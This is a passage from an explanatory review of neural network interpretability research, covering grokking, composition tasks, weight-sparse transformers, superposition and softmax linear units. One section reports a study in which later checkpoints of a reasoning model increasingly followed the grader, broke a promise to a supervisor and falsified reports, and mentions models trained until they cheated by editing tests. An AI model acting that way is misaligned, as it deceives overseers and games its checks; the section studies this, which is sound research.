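The brackets on the right contain the sums of the two points' coordinates, which are twice the coordinates of the midpoint. A layer whose neurons all shift both waves equally therefore receives only the midpoint. If the shifts differ, the neurons together can keep both points' positions, and the possible inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

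Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured these shifts in 703 trained networks with one hidden layer. The shifts were mostly equal or nearly equal with both fixed and learned attention. The torus appeared in MLPs that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. This is a clear effect of architecture, although the researchers stress that the midpoints are a flattened version of the torus and count both as forms of one solution.

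Their own data show that the kind of attention still makes some difference. They recalculated Zhong and colleagues' two measures over every combination of inputs and outputs and found that neither always distinguishes the two designs. But on a statistical measure of the distance between two sets of results, the designs differed by about 0.03 in their wave shifts and by 0.77 in gradient symmetricity. Some neurons in the networks with learned attention also carried an extra wave in a + b, which suggests that attention does a little of the multiplication that Clock requires. The two designs were also trained with different learning rates and weight decay, so attention may not be the only cause of these differences.

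Whether these networks use the same algorithm depends on the level of description. McCracken and colleagues refer to the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows and the way it physically carries out that procedure. For example, two programs can search a network of roads in the same order but store the list of places to visit differently. A description of the circles and how they combine is short and applies to many networks, but it doesn't predict how a network will respond to a small change in one embedding. That response, as measured by gradient symmetricity, can vary a great deal.

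Sun and Toneva reach a similar view through theory. They define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of detail because they found that a definition of equivalence fails without one. They also applied their comparison of internal activations to language models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Models of different sizes scored 0.73 for similarity within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13. The families differ in many ways, so this result can't show which setting caused the difference, but it suggests that an explanation of a small model may sometimes apply to a larger one from the same family.

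### Composing rules or memorising answers

The size of a network's starting weights can change its answers as well as its method. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, designed a task in which two plausible ways of fitting the training data give different answers to a new question. Each input contains a number x and two of four instructions:

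| Instruction | Operation |
|---|---|
| 1 | add 5 |
| 2 | add 1 |
| 3 | subtract 2 |
| 4 | subtract 8 |

There are 16 ordered pairs of instructions. For 14 of them, the training data gave the result of carrying out both instructions in order. For the pair (3, 4), the researchers deliberately used x − 6 instead of the correct x − 10. They left the pair (4, 3) out of training.

If x is 50, a network that has learned the individual instructions should answer 40 for the pair 4, 3. A network that ignores the order of the instructions should reuse the exception and answer 44. Both networks fit the training data equally well.

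Zhang and colleagues drew the starting weights of each layer with standard deviation

1/d^γ

where d is the number of inputs to the layer. With 256 inputs, γ = 0.5 gives 0.063 and γ = 0.75 gives 0.016. Transformers with small starting weights mostly answered x − 10, and those with larger ones mostly answered x − 6. When the weights were larger still and the network was deep, it did badly even on new values of x with pairs it had seen in training.

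The networks' internal structure is consistent with their answers. In the two-layer networks that composed instructions, the first layer combined x separately with each instruction, and the second layer combined the results. In the networks that ignored order, the first layer merged the two instructions into one code, and the second layer combined that code with x. With small starting weights, many neurons in the first attention layer ended up with nearly the same incoming weights, and the embeddings of the numbers lined up in numerical order.

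The researchers argue that small weights have to grow before the network can fit anything, which favours solutions that need less growth. Composing requires four operations, while treating mirrored pairs as equal requires ten rules, one for each of the four doubled instructions and six mixed pairs. This matches the difference between the lazy and rich regimes, and here the rich solution is also easier to explain.

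Zhang and colleagues trained with nine learning rates for each seed, kept the highest accuracy for each of the two possible answers, and averaged the results over three seeds. This shows which solutions a given starting scale can produce, but it may make the boundary look cleaner than in ordinary training. A version of GPT-2 showed the same pattern on this task over four runs.

Small starting weights again did better on three more language-like tests of composition and reasoning. On COGS, which tests whether a model can interpret new combinations of familiar words and structures, models with small and large starting weights both exceeded 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence but differed on unfamiliar ones. In these tests, however, the small starting weights were paired with strong weight decay and the large ones with weak weight decay, so the results don't separate the effect of starting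 weights from that of weight decay.

### Grokking

Weight decay and the initial scale also affect when a network changes from memorising to using a rule. In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small transformers could reach near-perfect accuracy on their training examples of modular arithmetic while doing little better than chance on the rest. Much later, sometimes after hundreds of thousands more steps, accuracy on the new examples rose abruptly to nearly 100%, which they called grokking. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that weight decay was essential in those first experiments. Nanda and colleagues found that the circular structure Clock uses forms gradually, before accuracy on new examples jumps. The jump comes as the network loses the weights that stored memorised answers.

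Researchers have since attributed the delay to causes including the slow formation of useful embeddings, unstable optimisers, and competition between memorising circuits and more efficient ones. One well-developed account attributes it to large initial weights combined with weak weight decay. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) summarises a proof by Boursier and colleagues that generalisation improves only after the network has fitted the training examples, while weight decay slowly shrinks the weights.

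A simple calculation gives the length of the wait. If only weight decay acts, the weights shrink like e^(−λt), where λ is its strength and t is time. Going from an initial scale α (no relation to the attention rate) down to 1 takes

t = (1/λ) ln α

With λ = 0.001, this time is about 2,300 units for α = 10 and 4,600 for α = 100. Halving λ doubles both. According to *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), earlier theoretical work proved that a network switches from its early, lazy solution to a later one after a time of this order. On this account, grokking is a move from the lazy regime to the rich one within a single run.

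Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, adds the learning rate η and the momentum β, which is the fraction of each step that carries over into the next. For weak weight decay, the delay should be proportional to

(1 − β)/(ηλ)

Kim derived this exactly for linear models and found that delays in modular addition followed the same scaling.

Real runs vary much more than these formulas suggest. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a two-layer MLP on addition with p = 97, using 20% of the 9,409 pairs for training and changing only the seed across five runs. Four runs generalised, with delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth had not generalised after 400,000 steps. Kim's formula gives the same time scale, 5,000 steps, for all five runs, so it can't explain a tenfold difference between seeds on its own.

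Manir and Rupa's main conclusion is that weight decay matters more than architecture. A network keeps its memorised answers if weight decay is too low and can't fit the training data if it is too high. In their earlier comparison, transformers took 2.18 times as long as MLPs to generalise. After they tuned the settings for each architecture, the ratio fell to 1.11, with average delays of 50,800 steps for transformers and 45,600 for MLPs. The two architectures still used different optimisers and very different amounts of weight decay, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

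Their results for four-layer MLPs show how easily one setting can hide the effect of another. They tried three activation functions under two sets of training conditions, with five seeds each:

| Activation function | Width 256, stronger weight decay, lower learning rate | Width 512, weaker weight decay, higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0 of 5 generalised | 5 of 5 |
| ReLU | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
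| Tanh | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

GELU looks like the worst choice under the first conditions but was the best under the second, where it generalised about four times as fast as ReLU. Manir and Rupa also report that four-layer MLPs fail where two-layer ones succeed, but they made that comparison with GELU under the first conditions. The table shows that a four-layer MLP can generalise every time with other settings.

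Weight decay may not be necessary for grokking. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a model in which the delay can persist without weight decay, and in which regularisation (a penalty such as weight decay) determines whether the network can reach a given level of test performance. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* describes weight decay as a threshold for the wave-like structure to form. Both papers separate whether a network finds the general solution from how long it takes, two questions that the early experiments tended to combine.

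Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that the same care should extend to larger models. They point out that most studies of circuits examine a single model, often at one point in training, and that even high-level findings can depend on the random seed. Repeating a full training run many times would cost too much for the largest models, so researchers often compare versions saved at different points in one run.

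### Saved versions of one large training run

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the Apollo Research and OpenAI study mentioned earlier, applied this approach to four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. All four came from one reinforcement learning run that aimed only at improving capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers wanted to know whether the model had learned to do what its developers and users want or what it expects the grader to reward. The two usually lead to the same behaviour during training, so the researchers had to create a case in which they differ, as in Zhang and colleagues' task.

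To change the model's beliefs, the researchers made two copies of each version and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred another, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the model follows the grader, each copy should use the style its grader rewards more often than the other copy does. The documents described only what people or graders wanted and never showed a model acting on it, so the model had no example to imitate.

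The researchers tested three harmless features of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law against one another in pairs, which required 36 trained copies of each version of o3. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three. Behaviour changed comparatively little over the run in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. This makes it less likely that later versions had merely become better at learning from documents, since that should have affected every pair.

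They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a particular editing tool, although it could complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. However, the trend was weaker on two of the four coding tests the researchers examined most closely, and for some pairs it was uncertain or slightly reversed.

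The results describe which considerations guide the model's behaviour but don't identify a circuit. They come from a single run, and the four versions share all their earlier training, so the results don't show how much another run would differ. In a partial check of the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known authority, and the method usually identified the right one.

They also compared two other models with versions that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. On a set of short programming problems, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Similar training had a much smaller effect on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for which the shift rose from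 2 to 15 points.

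## Language models trained with most weights set to zero

Researchers can add a training constraint meant to make the algorithm a network learns readable, instead of decoding whichever algorithm training selects. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others, so tracing even a simple computation means following a huge number of weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A weight of zero is equivalent to a missing connection. The number of connections is strictly limited, but training still determines where they go.

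### How training produces the zeros

OpenAI built the models, which resemble GPT-2. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, called channels, for each token. They were trained on Python code that larger models had generated, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

After every update, the training program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the others to zero. For example, if it keeps two weights out of four and an update produces 0.9, −0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the last two become zero. If the next update produces 0.8, −0.3, 0.4 and 0, the second weight becomes zero and the third becomes nonzero again. Training can therefore keep improving the choice of which weights are nonzero.

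The program starts with a dense model, in which all weights can be nonzero, and steadily lowers the fraction that can be nonzero over the first half of training. If the final fraction is one in a thousand, about half the weights are still nonzero a quarter of the way through training. As the number of nonzero weights, L₀, falls, the learning rate has to rise in proportion to 1/√L₀. Without this adjustment, lowering the fraction gradually gave no benefit.

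Gao and colleagues also limited activations, keeping only the largest quarter of them at various points in each layer. Some activation sparsity helped, but too much made the models worse without making them easier to interpret. They kept one component dense, a table of how often each token follows each other token. This table adds directly to the model's final scores, so the sparse weights don't have to store these frequencies.

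### Finding the smallest circuit for a task

To measure how readable the models were, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. In one, it must close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because adding an item requires different code for each.

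For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They divided the model into nodes. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Every node gets an adjustable score and stays in the circuit only if its score is positive. A separate round of training then adjusts the scores, but not the model's weights, to minimise

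task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c sets how strongly the search prefers small circuits. The activation of a removed node stays fixed at its average over the training data. The search stops at a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models with the same pretraining loss (loss on ordinary text prediction). The sparse models' circuits were sufficient for the tasks by construction. Removing only these circuits severely damaged performance, so they were also necessary.

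For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and the model less capable. However, a wider model has smaller circuits and a lower loss than a narrower one with the same number of nonzero weights. The wider model can learn any arrangement of connections that the narrower one can, plus many others, and its neurons have fewer connections on average.

The wider model nevertheless takes more bits to describe, because the description must include the positions of the nonzero weights. Specifying the positions of 1,000 nonzero weights takes about 8,100 bits if there are 100,000 possible positions and about 11,400 bits if there are a million. So a model can become easier to understand while its full description gets longer. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

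### A circuit that closes strings

The circuit for matching quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges. It works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP block read the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both types of mark, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones, so it records the type.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The final token's query is constant and positive, so it matches the opening quote and copies its type. The copied value then raises the score of the matching closing quote.

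To illustrate the second step with invented numbers, suppose the opening quote has a match score of 6 and 19 other tokens have scores of 0. Attention gives the quote a share of e⁶/(e⁶ + 19), or about 0.955. If the type signal is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, the final token receives about +0.955 or −0.955, so the two types are easy to tell apart.

The two neurons and the two attention channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find the circuit by reading the weights, without knowing the task in advance. Across the whole training set, one of its nodes is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. Other nodes were less consistent in meaning.

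### Predicting a failure on long lists

In the bracket-counting task, the model has to close a flat list such as [1, 2 with one bracket and an inner list such as [[1, 2 with two. The embedding of an opening bracket activates three residual channels, and an attention head in layer 2 combines them into a single bracket signal. This head gives every token nearly equal weight, so it computes

depth signal = (number of opening brackets) / (number of tokens)

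up to a constant factor. A second head, in layer 4, works as a threshold. It becomes active only when the depth signal is high enough, and then makes the model predict two closing brackets.

An average is a poor way to count brackets because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the model classifies a list as nested when the average is above 0.07. In 20 tokens, one opening bracket gives 0.05 and two give 0.10, so the model classifies both lists correctly. But two brackets in 40 tokens also give 0.05, so the model should misclassify a long nested list as flat. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list could cause the opposite error by raising the average above the threshold.

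Gao and colleagues tested both predictions and found them correct. The complete model, not just the extracted circuit, made the long-list error, and the error closely tracked the strength of the depth signal. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. These results are stronger evidence for the explanation than a simple circuit diagram, because the explanation predicted behaviour on inputs that the researchers had not used to find the circuit.

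The bracket circuit is harder to isolate than the string circuit. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The simplified description leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. The researchers removed parts that seemed redundant and rescaled two signals to compensate. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without the task as a guide.

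They analysed a third circuit less completely. It tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code creates the set or string. When the name appears later, another head attends to the copied name and retrieves the type. Each of the three analyses took a researcher about a day, and the team had chosen these tasks because their circuits looked simple.

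### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

A search for the smallest circuit can find one that the full model doesn't use. Drori (2026, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*) trained two-layer sparse models on short stories and applied nearly the same search. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, as OpenAI had also found. The circuits looked interpretable, but four further tests showed that some were misleading.

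In the first, Drori replaced a sensible task with a meaningless one. The original task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", or "she" for a female name. The new task was to answer "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit with over 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task. The model had never learned the meaningless task, so the search must have built a solution from parts that served other purposes.

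Other circuits gave the right answers but computed them differently from the complete model. In the complete model, one attention head attended specifically to the name, but in the extracted circuit it attended equally to every token. Some nodes also responded to different inputs. One responded to male names in the complete model and to female names in the circuit.

The last test used sentences such as "when mia was at the park, leo urged", where the next word should be "her". All the examples used to search for circuits had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name or the opposite of the one that matches the second. These rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. On such sentences, the complete model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it couldn't have been using the second rule.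 Yet many of the 77 successful searches found a circuit that used it.

Removing nodes can create new behaviour. For example, if two nodes add +5 and −5 to the score of an answer, they cancel in the complete model, but a search can keep the first, remove the second and gain 5 points. Normalisation can have a similar effect, because it magnifies the smaller residual stream left when most nodes are gone, so a weak signal can determine the answer. When Drori held the normalisation factors at their original values, the circuits became much larger and generalised better in one model but worse in another.

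These results are evidence against using circuit size to measure understanding, but not necessarily against sparse training. Drori blames the search method. His search set removed activations to zero, while OpenAI's replaced them with their averages, which he thinks may give more faithful circuits. When he used averages, his pronoun circuit had about 100 nodes instead of 10. OpenAI's bracket circuit also passed a test that many of Drori's circuits failed, by correctly predicting new errors in the complete model.

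A researcher who replied to the post suggested a stricter search. After the search chooses which nodes to keep, an adversary would remove some of the others, trying to make the result as bad as possible. A circuit that depends on a convenient cancellation would then fail. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuit size is only a proxy and that their circuits don't meet the strictest existing standard, which requires any two activations with supposedly the same meaning to be interchangeable.

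### Explaining one weight at a time

Another way to avoid choosing tasks is to examine when individual weights matter. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) counts a weight as interpretable if a short rule identifies the places in a text where that weight matters.

They set one weight to zero and found where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then looked at those passages, with up to eight tokens on either side, and wrote 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. A rule might be "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule f, they removed the weight everywhere except where f was true and calculated

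recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀)/(L_∅ − L₀)

Here L₀ is the loss of the intact model, L_∅ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L_f is the loss with the weight restored only where f is true. They also restored the weight only where f is false and called the resulting recovery the inverse. For example, if removing a weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010, and restoring it only where f is true lowers the loss to 2.0001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where f is false lowers the loss to 2.0009, the inverse is 0.1.

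A rule's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, which is 0.9 in this example. A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. Without the second condition, a rule that always applies would count as an explanation of every weight.

With 100 attempts per weight, some rules will fit by luck. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested each winning rule on new text. For the strictest measure, the robust rate, the rule's average score over ten new samples had to pass and also be reliably better than an uninformative rule would achieve. The table shows the share of sampled nonzero weights in MLP blocks that passed:

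| Model | Same text | One new sample | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model (varied text) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

OpenAI's model passes about three times as often as Pythia on the original text. Its robust rate is nearly 40 times Pythia's, because most of the apparent explanations in Pythia, the dense model, fit the original text only by coincidence.

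Python code may also be easier to describe with such rules than general text, so the fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which learned from the same stories. These probably differ in more than sparsity, though. The only dense model Drori lists has a width of 128, while his sparse model with about 98% zeros has a width of 1,024. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe the sparse one as a sparse core joined to a dense output head, which reduces the model's ability less than making everything sparse. Drori doesn't mention such a head in his own account. He describes sparse models trained alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations.

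Even in the best case, about 85% of the surviving weights have no robust explanation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard their rates as lower bounds, since the rules mostly test one to three neighbouring tokens and can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". For one weight in OpenAI's string-closing circuit, the best score rose from −0.98 to 0.83 when rules could look at the previous eight tokens as well as the current one. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effect on the loss were robustly interpretable.

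The explanations are also incomplete, because they describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes. They can still reveal detail that can't be seen by looking only at whole neurons. For example, one neuron in OpenAI's model seems to detect numbers, but its nine incoming weights have separate rules, including rules for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

### The cost of sparse training

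Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these units are about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip. They help little when the nonzero weights are scattered, because almost every block is mostly zeros. Training also has to calculate gradients for the zero weights to determine which should become nonzero again.

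Better software could reduce the compute that sparse models need, but the researchers don't expect these models ever to be as efficient as dense ones or as capable as the best models. They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, Barez and colleagues still listed this as an unsolved problem. In a post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the project says that having to train new models is a downside, which they accept because the circuits are so clean.

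One proposal is to build a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and look for types of circuit that dense models might share. Another is to explain only a narrow but important part of a large model's behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. Gao and colleagues accept that complex behaviour might need enormous circuits, which people could study only with automated help, and that some behaviour may have no simple description.

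### Bridges to existing models

To apply sparse circuits to an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. A bridge sits before each attention block and each MLP block. The training objective rewards accurate translation in both directions. It also rewards hybrids, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, for matching the dense model's predictions.

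The researchers then changed one channel at a time in the sparse model and carried each change over to a four-layer dense model. In the first test, the input contained a double-quoted string, and they set the quote-type channel to the value it would have for a single-quoted string. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In the second test, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line should end with a colon, and the dense model's output moved in the expected direction, but by less.

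These interventions show that the two models represent some of the same information in ways a bridge can translate, but not that the dense model follows the same steps. The researchers call the results preliminary, and each comes from one hand-picked channel in a small model.

Later work has avoided training a sparse model from scratch. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix W of an existing model as a product of two sparse matrices:

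W ≈ AB

Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, forms a unit with only a few inputs and outputs. The researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small with such products, which left 26.77 million nonzero weights. Prediction loss was 3.90 at first and 3.44 after they adjusted the surviving values. A model that they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but needed 2.9 billion tokens of text instead of 21 million. (The smaller figure leaves out the text used to train GPT-2 in the first place.)

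Yan and colleagues then extracted circuits for four tasks. The methods did about equally well on two of them. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch hardly reduced its performance or even improved it, so the circuit was not necessary for the task. However, only about 68% of the weights in these models were zero, compared with 99.9% in OpenAI's sparsest models, so the study did not test the most extreme sparse training.

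They also tried the method on a model with 27 billion weights and again found circuits with fewer connections than a rival method produced. But they replaced only one matrix, so most of that model remained as hard to interpret as before. Many of the units they inspected in GPT-2 had a recognisable meaning, but they warn against assuming that each unit is independent or has only one meaning.

Deleting weights from a finished model doesn't have the same effect. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), deleting 70% or 90% of the weights in a vision transformer left its circuits with about three or nine times fewer weights, respectively. But the whole network shrank by about as much, so the circuits were no smaller as a share of it. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) made activations sparse, rather than weights, in a small story-writing model. Its neurons were much easier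 to describe than those of a dense model with the same loss.

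## Models with altered activation functions and layers

Setting most weights to zero removes most of a network's connections but leaves its activation functions and layers unchanged. Other researchers have redesigned those parts, often to make each neuron respond to only one thing. Whether this can work depends on why neurons respond to several things.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this with a very small network. Its input x is a list of five numbers, each standing for a feature, such as a dog's snout in an image. A feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the five numbers into two and then tries to recover them:

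h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each of the five columns of W gives one feature a direction in the two-dimensional space of h, and b contains a bias for each output. As *Alternative models of superposition* points out, the network has only 15 trainable numbers. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance:

L = Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

When the five features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four features in two pairs, and the features in each pair point in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

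Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart. If the first feature has the value 1, the directions have length 1 and the biases are zero, the five outputs before the ReLU are

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

The ReLU removes the negative errors but leaves the two false signals of 0.31. A negative bias can remove those too, but it also weakens the true signal, so trained networks end up with slightly negative biases and slightly larger weights.

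A smaller case shows why sparsity matters. Suppose a network has to fit two equally important features into one dimension, and each is active with probability p = 1 − S. The network can store the first exactly and always guess the average for the second, which gives an expected error of p/3 − p²/4. Or it can represent the two in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and no bias. It then makes mistakes only when both are active, and the expected error is p²/3.

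| Probability that a feature is active | Error if one is dropped | Error if they share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.098 | 0.270 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Sharing is better whenever p is below 4/7, or about 57%. Elhage and colleagues found an abrupt switch of this kind both in theory and in trained networks. Without the ReLU, sharing is never better.

Making the network wider doesn't necessarily separate the features. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of model on 10,000 equally important features, of which about 50 were active at a time. Narrow networks stored some features and ignored others that were statistically identical. Above a critical width, networks stored them all. The critical width is roughly proportional to

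E ln(n/E)

where n is the number of features and E is the average number active. For E = 50 this is about 265, and for E = 100 about 460, up to a constant factor. The stored features outnumbered the dimensions on both sides of the transition, so the extra width first went into storing more features. Beyond it, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/width as the features interfered with each other less.

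Superposition is a form of compression that makes weights harder to read. In the pentagon arrangement of five features, WᵀW connects every input to every output. That makes 25 connections, though the task needs only five, one to copy each feature. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and other researchers dispute that superposition is the main reason real networks have polysemantic neurons.

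### Different solutions with the same loss

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) studied a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own. A fixed random matrix compressed 512 features, about eight of them active at a time, into 64 inputs, and the network had to recover the features using 1,024 ReLU neurons. Jermyn and colleagues presented each feature separately and called a neuron monosemantic if more than 99.9% of its total response came from one feature.

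Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. With the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one monosemantic neuron, and five had two. With low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features, so spare neurons alone don't guarantee interpretable ones.

Because the monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, Jermyn and colleagues tried starting training with biases of about −1. At first, the rest of each neuron's input was typically no more than about 0.125, so no neuron fired and all the gradients were zero. They therefore applied a little weight decay to the biases alone, which slowly moved them towards zero until neurons began to fire. They switched the decay off for the second half of training, so it didn't affect which solutions were minima of the loss. This method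 produced mostly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried.

Starting with negative biases slightly raised the loss in networks with 256 to 512 neurons and slightly lowered it in those with more than 512, so the method needs wide layers to avoid a higher loss. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation that wide layers require by deleting connections at random, but even modest deletion raised the loss significantly.

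With 64 inputs, 65 neurons remained polysemantic, and each responded to most features. There were 33 such neurons with 32 inputs and 130 with 128 inputs. Together these neurons computed a simple linear function that adjusted how confident the network was in its outputs. But the researchers could not work out the algorithm of the most polysemantic networks, although those had the same loss.

In a second task, which required computing absolute values, negative biases were not enough, and training also needed a high learning rate or slower weight decay. The researchers chose the artificial features in both tasks, so they could recognise a monosemantic neuron immediately, but nobody has a list of the features in a language model.

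### Softmax linear units

In real language models, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage shared neurons by changing the activation function. Most activation functions treat each neuron separately, whereas the softmax linear unit (SoLU) makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x)_i = x_i · e^(x_i) / Σ_j e^(x_j)

In a layer of eight neurons, the signals (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0) both have length 4. SoLU reduces the 4 in the first signal only to about 3.5. It reduces each 2 in the second to 0.44, so that signal's length falls to 0.9. A feature therefore has more influence if it sits in a single neuron than if it is spread over several.

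SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but models using it performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalisation after SoLU. At sizes up to 50 billion parameters, the resulting models performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size and trained less than 1% more slowly.

To test readability, the researchers looked at text on which a neuron fired strongly and spent one or two minutes on each neuron, without knowing which model it came from. They marked it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. They judged 60 neurons from each model:

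| Size of model | Ordinary model | SoLU with normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The difference in the largest model is about five neurons, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that larger models may have more sophisticated features that take longer to recognise. They also tested a 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU, and it scored about halfway between the other two, so some of the gain probably came from normalisation rather than SoLU.

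Normalisation could also restore the strength of spread-out features. In the example with eight neurons, it rescales both signals to a length of 2.8, so the one that SoLU had nearly erased is again as strong as the other. The researchers had judged neurons by their activations before normalisation, but the rest of the network receives the activations after it.

Elhage and colleagues checked for hidden features by comparing activations before and after normalisation. One researcher took a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts, and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this pattern. After normalisation, many more of the weak activations came from unrelated text. The check was informal, covered only one neuron in detail and was not blinded, but the effect was large. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU may make some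 features easier to read by hiding others, and that anyone who looked only at SoLU's output might wrongly believe they had seen all the features.

The researchers later became more pessimistic about the readability test. It shows only whether a neuron has one meaning when it fires strongly, so a design that encourages strong, clean activations can do well on it even if weak activations still mix meanings as much as before.

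The same problem can arise in any redesign that constrains one component. If the constraint makes the loss harder to reduce, training may move the difficult part of the computation into an unconstrained component. A fair test of a redesign therefore has to cover the rest of the model as well as the part that became readable.

### Removing normalisation

Layer normalisation also complicates the analysis of ordinary transformers. Suppose an attention head adds 1 to a channel of the residual stream, and normalisation divides the stream by its standard deviation, which is 2. The next layer receives 0.5 from this head. If an unrelated MLP block raises the standard deviation to 4, the next layer receives only 0.25, although the head's output is unchanged. Each component therefore affects almost every later one through this shared divisor. Researchers often treat the divisor as a constant, an approximation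 that makes it easy to separate the contributions of different components.

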